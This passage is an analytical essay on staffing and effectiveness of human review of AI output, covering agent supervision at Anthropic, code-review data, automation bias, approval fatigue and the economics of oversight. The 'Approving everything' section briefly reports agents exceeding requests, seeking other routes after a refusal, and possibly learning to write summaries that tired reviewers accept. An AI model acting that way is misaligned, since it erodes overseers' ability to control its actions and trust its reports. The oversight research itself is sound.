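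The number of staff matters most when many cars need help at once. Both the waiting formula and the fan-out formula treat requests as independent, but cars in the same city share roads, weather and an electricity supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute. This keeps 50 of the 70 staff busy and leaves 20 free. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights in several districts, and 600 cars each send an extra request at once. The staff would need almost nine minutes to answer these even if they dealt with nothing else. Because the usual requests keep arriving, clearing the backlog would take half an hour, with some of the cars standing in the middle of junctions.

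That half hour would barely change a yearly average. To prepare for it, a company can keep staff in reserve or design cars that get out of the way safely without an answer. It can also let one person answer the same question for many cars, although a wrong answer would then affect all of them. Other automated systems can have similar surges. For instance, a bank's agents might all start escalating the same kind of payment after a faulty software update.

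### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

The most detailed account of people supervising AI agents at work comes from Anthropic, which makes such agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output".

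The study draws on internal records, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*. It assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. It calculates agent hours by adding up the running time of each agent and any subagents (agents to which the first one hands parts of the task), leaving out only waits of more than 30 minutes. An employee can therefore add ten agent hours with one instruction if ten subagents work on the job for an hour. A ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour doesn't mean that each employee has six full-time workers to supervise, or that the agents get six times as much done.

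Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. This figure measures unused agent time, so it doesn't by itself show that there is a severe shortage of people or that anything went unchecked. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An employee might give an agent a task before lunch and read the result an hour later, with almost no inconvenience to anyone. For oversight, an agent that waits for instructions is also better than one that carries on without them.

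The time needed to read the agents' output is more relevant. Hochstein takes these figures from a chart in the study, which assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week of a person's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of what her agents wrote. Much of that text probably doesn't need a reader because it consists of intermediate steps, and engineers can also check code by running it. Still, someone or something has to choose which part she reads, and the quality of the supervision depends on that choice. The lawyers could in principle read everything, but it would take about two thirds of their week.

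Employees have responded by spending more of their time managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". It rose from 10% of interactive sessions with agents in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The infrastructure team's share was 29%. Meta-work includes writing instructions and building tools to track agents as well as reviewing their output, so the 22% overstates the share spent on oversight. These figures are also shares of sessions, not of the working day.

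One engineer complained that agents don't distinguish between urgent and trivial requests, comparing them to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened and is just as insistent as another who is bleeding. Staff have tried using an agent to sort the other agents' requests. This gets urgent requests handled sooner, but the total amount of work stays the same, and any urgent request that the sorting agent mistakes for a trivial one will wait longer than before.

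Two other changes at Anthropic could make reviewers scarcer. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, which leaves less time for reviewing. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, Diario TI reports, although the company was still hiring more technical staff overall. Junior engineers become experienced reviewers in a few years, so a company that hires few of them may later have to recruit reviewers from elsewhere.

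Anthropic is an unusual company to generalise from, as the study acknowledges. It sells the agents, its staff face strong pressure to use them, and it had reorganised its work around them earlier than most companies. The study also found no difference between code written by people and code written by agents in several signs of later correction or deletion. Those signs miss some aspects of quality, as the study notes, but they do not suggest that the unread output was causing obvious problems.

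### What happened when a software company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on reviewers. The researchers studied an anonymous, medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can comment on and approve before someone merges it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, along with records of who used AI tools and how much. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

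| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. By the staffing formula, if each reviewer spent the same total time on reviews as before, the share of pull requests reviewed multiplied by the minutes per review had to fall by about half. A typical pull request was also longer, so a careful review should have taken more time.

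The company made up the difference largely by sending code to automated reviewers. The median developer who reviewed code still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that reviewers could do only a fixed number of thorough reviews and dealt with the rest quickly. A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, and nobody recorded how long the reviews took.

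The waiting times changed as queueing theory would predict. He and colleagues measured the time within which nine out of ten merged pull requests were finished. It rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because fewer changes joined the slow part of the queue, so a manager who saw only that figure would have concluded that the review problem had gone away.

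#### Was it a shortage?

If the company had needed all the human review it used to do, more bad code would probably have got through once it did less. The merge rate fell slightly, but this is hard to interpret because the company had changed its requirements for merging. Later changes to the code are more informative. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Once the researchers had accounted for how busy authors were, authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

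These results are evidence against the simple account in which AI produces more code than a company's reviewers can handle and the product fails as a result. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers were good enough to replace it. Either explanation would fit Brandwine's view that repeated human approval adds little.

But the measures are crude. Security holes that nobody has exploited yet don't lead to reverts, and neither does working code that nobody understands. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises, if other pull requests increase faster. Here, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out slower damage.

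The study supports only the claim that demand for review outgrew the supply of thorough human review and that the company chose to do without part of it, which is narrower than its title might suggest. Whether the company should have hired more reviewers depends on what the missing reviews would have caught, which the data can't show. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. A company with older, more tangled software might have had problems sooner.

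### Code review elsewhere

Data from public code repositories cover more organisations in less detail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. It counts a pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than the author formally reviewed it. The review rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use. It was typically lower for those with such signs, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

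This gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors at the most automated end of the range, the review rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI coding agents were in use, and it fell less far, to about 40%, in repositories that were active throughout. Part of the difference therefore comes from who these people are and where they work. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which fits what happened at He and colleagues' company.

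*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without any explicit review. Developers with little or no ownership of the code they were changing got these contributions approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Newcomers' changes should ideally get more scrutiny, since newcomers know less about what they might break. But open-source projects often rely on volunteers, so we can't infer much from their low review rate about companies that pay their reviewers.

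*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than those written by people, and takes this as a sign that reviewers engage with them more. Pull requests from all five agents were merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they tended to be smaller and more focused. At He and colleagues' company, by contrast, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, even after allowing for their size.

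The rates therefore depend heavily on the project, the agent and the counting method. "Reviewed" can mean that someone wrote a comment, clicked a button or ran another AI system on the code. The company that He and colleagues studied could truthfully have announced that automated reviews had risen from 19% to 84% of pull requests, even though written human comments fell by nearly half in the same period.

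### Reviewers and governance staff outside software

Software companies keep unusually good records of who reviewed what, but the evidence for other office work is mostly anecdotal. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang, draws on an industry panel in New Zealand and conversations with organisations. They report that an employee with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. According to Tate and Yang, the drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but the reviewer now does more than 80%.

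If a report takes half an hour to write and a hypothetical three hours to review, one writer can keep six reviewers fully occupied. Few organisations employ six expert reviewers for every writer. Tate and Yang say that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes just "let it go", and they also describe burnout and high turnover. When experienced reviewers leave, their replacements may be less experienced and sign off AI-written material more readily. This would count as an improvement under the staffing formula, since the new reviewers need fewer minutes per case.

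The article is a commentary and gives no sample size or method, so its percentages are best read as the impressions of people who do this work. They still fit the pattern in the software studies, where producing the work became much faster but checking it did not.

Other figures cover governance staff, who write policies, assess risks and check compliance but mostly don't review individual decisions. KRDO's *The AI governance confidence gap* reports 3,004 job advertisements for people to build or deploy AI in eight EU countries in mid-2026 and 446 for people to govern it, a ratio of about seven to one. Vanta, which sells compliance software, wrote the article using figures from another firm, Axipro.

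The seven-to-one ratio is weak evidence of a shortage. The search used only English terms, so it missed jobs advertised in other languages, and the true ratio is probably narrower, according to the article. Advertisements also measure whom companies want to hire, not whom they already employ, so a bank that built up its compliance department last year would not be counted. The two categories add up to 3,450 advertisements, but the article's figure for the number analysed is 3,519. Even with perfect data, a seven-to-one ratio would not clearly indicate a shortage, because one compliance officer may be enough for seven engineers working on the same product but far too few for seven who each build a different hiring tool.

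### What companies would have to disclose

The figures from Anthropic and from He and colleagues' company establish that people with AI tools can produce code faster than their colleagues can read it. They also show that companies adapt by reading less of the code, approving more of it without comment or having software review it. Waymo's figures show that a few dozen people can answer requests for help from a large fleet, at least on an ordinary day. These figures don't establish how many supervisors any of the three companies should have.

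Headcount alone also would not show whether a company has enough reviewers. The three invented companies below have the same number of reviewers, and each reviewer has 336 minutes a day for reviewing.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Reviewers on duty | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Share sent for review | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Minutes per review | 6 | 1 | 10 |
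| Reviews completed a day | 5,000 | 30,000 | 3,024 |
| Cases added to the backlog each day | 0 | 0 | 1,976 |

Company B could say that people review most of its decisions, and Company C could say that its reviews are the most thorough. Readers need the share of decisions reviewed, the minutes spent on each review and the size of the backlog together to see that B's reviewers are rushing and that C is falling further behind every day.

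A useful disclosure would start with the share of decisions that no person examined, and would count automated reviews separately. It would give the median time per case and the time for the fastest tenth, because the median can hide thousands of approvals that took a second each. It would report the size of the backlog and the longest waits on the worst days of the year, when a surge is most likely to have overwhelmed the staff. Companies whose reviewers can't cover for one another would give these figures separately for each language or specialism.

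Companies may already have much of this information. Cigna kept a monthly scorecard of how many cases each medical director cleared, and He and colleagues found most of what they needed in the software company's own records. The Digital Services Act shows that a law can require large companies to publish staffing figures, though it doesn't make them report how long a moderator spends on each post.

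Publishing figures would also tempt companies to game them. If a regulator expects six minutes per case, reviewers can leave a file open for six minutes without reading it and then approve it. He and colleagues make a similar point about their company's target, the number of merged pull requests, which recorded the gain in speed but not the loss of human review. They recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of reviews as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review.

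A company could find out how many minutes a case needs, which timesheets can't show, by giving comparable sets of cases, with the same kinds of planted errors, to reviewers who have two, six or 20 minutes for each. If the reviewers catch no more errors in 20 minutes than in six, Company A's 90 reviewers are spending enough time on each case. If they catch many more, Company A would need 298 reviewers to give all 5,000 cases 20 minutes each.

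## Whether reviewers catch the errors

Extra minutes per case are worth paying for only if reviewers use them to improve decisions, and reviewers can also make decisions worse. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 300 errors in 10,000 decisions. Reviewers correct 40% of the errors, leaving 180. They also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions, which adds 194 errors, so the total rises from 300 to 374.

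The company might not notice how many errors its reviewers miss. They overrode 314 decisions, or 3.1%, and the software's error rate is 3%, so a manager comparing the two figures would think the reviewers were catching nearly everything. Only 120 of the overrides were right, but the company can't learn that without having someone decide the cases again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the error rate as one check on whether people are really reviewing decisions, and this does expose reviewers who never override the software.

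### When review is worth its cost

The condition given earlier for review to reduce errors treated all errors as equally bad. A fuller version also counts the harm each kind does and the price of the review. As before, e is the software's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers correct and f the share of correct decisions they spoil. Let H be the harm done by an uncorrected error, S the harm done by a spoiled decision and R the cost of reviewing one decision. Review is worthwhile if:

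c × e × H > f × (1 − e) × S + R

Suppose the 10,000 decisions are an insurer's denials. Each wrong denial does $1,000 of harm to a patient, and each needless reversal costs the insurer $300 for a useless test. Reviewers prevent $120,000 of harm and add $58,200 in test costs, a net gain of $6.18 per denial. At $40 an hour, that gain covers about nine minutes of a reviewer's time, so a six-minute review is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors.

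A 20-minute review costs $13.33. If reviewers still made 2% of correct decisions wrong, they would have to catch about 64% of errors to justify that cost, and about 71% to do better than the six-minute review.

Reviewers can also change the result without getting better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates how well people can distinguish two things from how readily they report a difference. Under its standard model, if the same reviewers objected only when they felt surer, they would catch about 22% of errors and spoil 0.5% of correct decisions. Total errors would fall to about 283. Whether the company should want this depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the insurer's figures, the reviewers who object more readily do more good.

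### People and software together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well software performed alone and how well the two performed together. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

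On average, people working with software did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the software (g = 0.46), but when the software alone was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. Software detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so adding human judgment raised the number of errors per 100 reviews from 27 to 31. In classifying pictures of birds, the software again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

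Most of those systems predate current language models. An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. It again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

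Having a person approve each decision is therefore a poor default for a company if the software is more accurate than that person. However, the experiments mostly measured average performance, which counts a disastrous error the same as a trivial one. In more than 95% of the 2024 systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

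### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why supervisors fail. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared to take over when they are most needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents and summarises the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of these agents have to follow plans, tool calls and long written explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them.

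Automation bias doesn't take years to develop. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for it in 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

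According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, in 55% of cases. They did not follow the advice blindly, since someone choosing between two applicants by coin toss would have agreed with it half the time. But the law expects them to reject advice more often when it is discriminatory, and they did not. They also departed from the fair AI's advice to suit their own preferences. The fair AI's advice reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

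The experiment gave the professionals a reason to discriminate, because their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier task. The discriminatory models predicted that performance more accurately than the fair ones. Real recruiters may face the same conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

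A 2025 hiring experiment at the University of Washington found a stronger effect. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people with no AI advice chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When they had advice from an AI that favoured one race, they chose the applicants it favoured up to 90% of the time. The advice introduced a bias that these reviewers hadn't shown without it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work. The result fits Sterz and colleagues' concern that some reviewers will agree with software just to avoid filing a report.

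Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates. Their accuracy improved overall, but they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong AI suggestion at a rate of about 7%. Studies in other medical fields have found rates of 6 to 11%. The experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and those with more professional experience relied on it less.

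### Rare errors and false confidence

People watching for a signal are more likely to miss it when it is rare and when they have been watching for longer, according to the vigilance research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, cites a similar finding on visual search by Wolfe and colleagues (2005).

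As software makes fewer errors, reviewers can spoil fewer correct decisions before they add more errors than they remove. This limit falls further if reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.4% of correct decisions if reviewers catch 40% of errors, and about 0.3% if they catch 30%.

Errors are also hard to catch when everything else looks normal. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the available checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions.

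Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

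A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from only six people. If the effect is real, an occasional alarming failure will keep reviewers alert for only the next case or two.

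Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. Either the feedback or practice may explain the improvement. A third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, so participants had far more reason to look for one than someone reviewing software that is nearly always right.

### Approving everything

Agents that ask permission for each step create a different problem, since the person may stop reading the requests or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the request didn't make clear what the user was approving. For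 example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

These reports show that more conscientious users wouldn't solve the whole problem, because even someone who reads a request carefully can't make an informed decision if it leaves out the consequences. The reports only cover cases where damage occurred, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong.

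*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Some practitioners had seen agents do more than asked within permitted folders, where no permission request would have stopped them. Agents also tend to look for another way to do something after a refusal, so a tired reviewer may have to refuse it twice.

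Mitchell and colleagues describe how approval fatigue could make the agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train the next version on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept. The risk is plausible, but they offer no experiment showing that it has happened.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Colonoscopy is the best test, because doctors can work with or without software that marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the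 introduction and 22.4% after.

Nobody assigned the procedures at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Such differences could help explain the fall of six percentage points in three months, which would otherwise be alarming.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and in 27.2% after the researchers removed it. Their odds of finding one were 7% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This estimate adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients. The interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill but excludes one as large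 as the 31% fall in odds that the Polish study estimated. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI and showed no lasting gain or loss afterwards.

The two studies used different measures and neither was randomised, so the Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. Still, it is a good reason not to treat rapid loss of skill as established. The doctors in both studies also kept performing colonoscopies themselves. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes a more worrying case, in which a lawyer spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none. That lawyer loses much more practice than the doctors did.

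### Reviewers who do catch errors

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports to investigate. Software gave them risk scores, some of which were wrong because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Because the errors arose during real work and nobody had planted them, the study is good evidence against the claim that people always defer to software.

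The hotline staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw the same few facts about each applicant as the AI had used, so they had little basis for deciding that a particular recommendation was wrong. Cigna's medical directors had even less basis if, as former employees said, they saw no patient files. Reviewers seem to do best when they have relevant information that the software lacks, which would also explain why they can improve on software that is usually more accurate than they are.

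Good tools can help reviewers use what they know. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. They were more accurate and took 24 to 34% less time when they used an AI assistant that supplied citations. The assistant helped them check the cases rather than giving them a finished decision to approve.

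Better presentation doesn't always make people more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were hardly more accurate. In an opinion article in *The Parliament Magazine*, researchers report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

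### Changing the job

Mitchell and colleagues want both developers and deployers to design with the reviewer's attention in mind. The table groups some of their proposals by the problem each one addresses.

| Problem | Change to the software | Change to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the recommendation | Teach reviewers which errors to expect |
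| Approval fatigue | Let the agent act alone within set limits, and group related actions into one review | Enforce breaks, rotate tasks and share long jobs between people |
| Missed errors | Plant known errors in the agent's output | Rest, rotate or retrain reviewers who miss them |
| Loss of skill | Let users decide whether and when to see the AI's answer | Have people regularly do the task without AI |

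They would also separate reviewers from anyone who benefits when the output is approved, and remove targets that reward volume. That fits the Joint Research Centre's interviews, since training a recruiter to notice discrimination won't help much if she believes her employer wants her to ignore it.

Some of these measures have drawbacks. Tracking how long reviewers take and how often they object is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may then adjust their pace and their objections to look good. People also tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, so a developer that competes on convenience has a reason to leave such features out. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the measures together. Their proposals combine findings from many fields, and the benefits of measures that work separately may not add up when a company adopts them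 all.

### What more staff could fix

Hiring more reviewers should help most where the existing ones are rushed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. These examiners had no AI recommendation to defer to, so time pressure can weaken review even without automation bias.

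Of the experiments on AI advice described here, only the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues deliberately varied how much time people had. The experts assessed half of the images under a time limit. They didn't abandon correct estimates more often under the limit, but they relied more on the AI, and when its advice misled them, their answers were further from the truth. More time might therefore make errors less serious without making them much rarer. The study had 28 participants and tested one kind of task, so this is only a first indication.

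Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They chose how long to spend, and fixing a defect takes time once someone has found it, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have raised the catch rate.

Some of the changes to the job also require more staff. If each reviewer at the hypothetical company that needed 90 spent a tenth of the working day practising without the software, the company would need 100. Breaks and rotation also require extra reviewers, so a company whose reviewers already work at full capacity can't easily adopt these changes.

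Hiring more reviewers doesn't change how rarely each one sees an error. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, each reviewer sees about 99 correct decisions for every wrong one, whether the company employs ten reviewers or a thousand. Hiring also won't help if all the reviewers see the same misleading recommendation first, lack the same document or have the same reason to approve. If the software is better than the reviewers at a task and they have no additional information, extra staff may just turn more correct decisions into wrong ones.

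### An experiment that would decide it

A company could test these explanations against one another with closed cases. Independent specialists would first decide each case without seeing the software's answer, to establish which decisions were wrong. The company would then mix the cases into its reviewers' ordinary work, without letting the results affect anyone, and randomly assign reviewers to four groups:

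| | See the recommendation first | Record their own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Six minutes per case | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| 20 minutes per case | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The company would measure the share of errors each group corrected and the share of correct decisions it changed to incorrect ones. Reviewers in groups 2 and 4 make their first decisions before the software can influence them, so those decisions would also show how accurate reviewers are on their own.

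The company needs about 97 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that catches 40% of errors and one that catches 60%. At an error rate of 1%, that means about 9,700 cases per group. Reviewing the cases for all four groups would take about 8,400 hours, or four weeks of work from 75 reviewers. The company would actually need somewhat more cases, because one reviewer's successes and failures aren't independent of each other. Planting errors in 10% of the cases would cut the work to about a tenth, but errors would then be more common, and reviewers would probably catch a larger share of them.

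If the groups with 20 minutes caught many more errors without spoiling more correct decisions, the company would have good evidence for hiring more reviewers. If recording a decision first helped as much at six minutes as at 20, the company should change the screen to require it before hiring anyone. If neither made much difference, Green's doubts about reviewers would apply to this company, and it would have to improve the software, give reviewers new information or stop presenting reviewers as a safeguard.

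To measure the effect of fatigue, the company would also need to compare reviewers who do this work all day with others who do it for two hours, giving both groups the same time per case. Loss of skill would take longer to measure. The company would have to keep some reviewers practising without the software for a year or more, and then test everyone on cases where the software is wrong.

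## Whether companies cut supervision to save money

A company could test its reviewers, find that they catch most errors, and still decide not to pay for them. The company pays their wages, but the harm they prevent would often fall on patients, applicants or users. Economists call harm to people outside a decision a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

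### A four-dollar review

As a hypothetical example, suppose software gets 5% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error does $2,000 of harm. If reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one, reviewing one decision averts 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $60, of expected harm. If a review costs $4, society as a whole gains an average of $56 from each one.

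Human review loses the company money if the company bears little of the harm. Suppose a review costs $4 and prevents an average of $60 in harm, but the company has to pay for harm only when someone appeals and wins. If 5% of the people harmed appeal and 40% of those win, the company bears 2% of the harm, so each review saves it $1.20. It would lose $2.80 on each review, so it skips them. Over 100,000 decisions, skipping review saves the company $280,000 and costs other people $5.88 million.

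Let B be the expected harm that one review averts, R its cost and k the share of the harm that the company bears. The company gains from reviewing only if:

k × B > R

In the example, the company starts paying for reviewers once its share of the harm, k, exceeds $4 ÷ $60, or about 6.7%. The threshold is low because the review costs so little compared with the harm it prevents. If the review averted only $10 of harm, k would have to exceed 40%.

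By this argument, companies should still supervise automated systems when much of the harm from errors falls on the company itself. When a software company ships bad code, its product breaks and its customers complain, but an employer that rejects a good applicant rarely hears about it. Review should therefore be thinnest where the people harmed can't see the error or can't take their business elsewhere. Reputation and managers' consciences also give companies a reason to review, though reputation matters only if people find out about the errors.

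### Making the company pay

The remedy is therefore to raise k. If the company had to fully compensate everyone it harmed, skipping the review would cost it $60 to save $4. It could still choose whether to avoid the harm by hiring reviewers, improving the software or no longer automating the decision, and it probably knows better than a legislator which is cheapest.

But most people who suffer from a wrong decision never complain, so compensating only those who do leaves k at 2%. A court could make the company pay more than the harm in each successful case. In the example, paying four times the harm would raise k to 8%, enough to make the review worthwhile. The company would have to pay 50 times the harm in each successful case to bear the full harm.

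A regulator could instead recheck a random 1% of decisions and fine the company for each error it found. To make up the missing $2.80 per review, the fine would have to exceed about $9,300. That is nearly five times the harm, because the regulator would find only one error in 100.

Both methods depend on someone recognising the errors and putting a price on them. They can also lead a company to make the opposite error. An insurer that pays a large penalty for each wrong denial, but none for a wrong approval, has a reason to approve useless tests.

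### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a widening gap between what companies automate and what they check. In their model, automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing costs fall and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on people's time and experience. They point out that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short code, which a person can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work falls into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable. Using unverified systems there becomes "privately rational", because the company keeps the gains while others share the risk.

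The model also predicts that qualified reviewers will become scarcer. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the number of future experts. The fall in junior hiring at Anthropic would fit this prediction, but one company's hiring figures are weak evidence. Companies also use the decisions that experts record to train the software that replaces those experts. If scarcity doubled the price of the four-dollar review to eight dollars, the company would pay for one only if it bore at least 13.3% of the harm.

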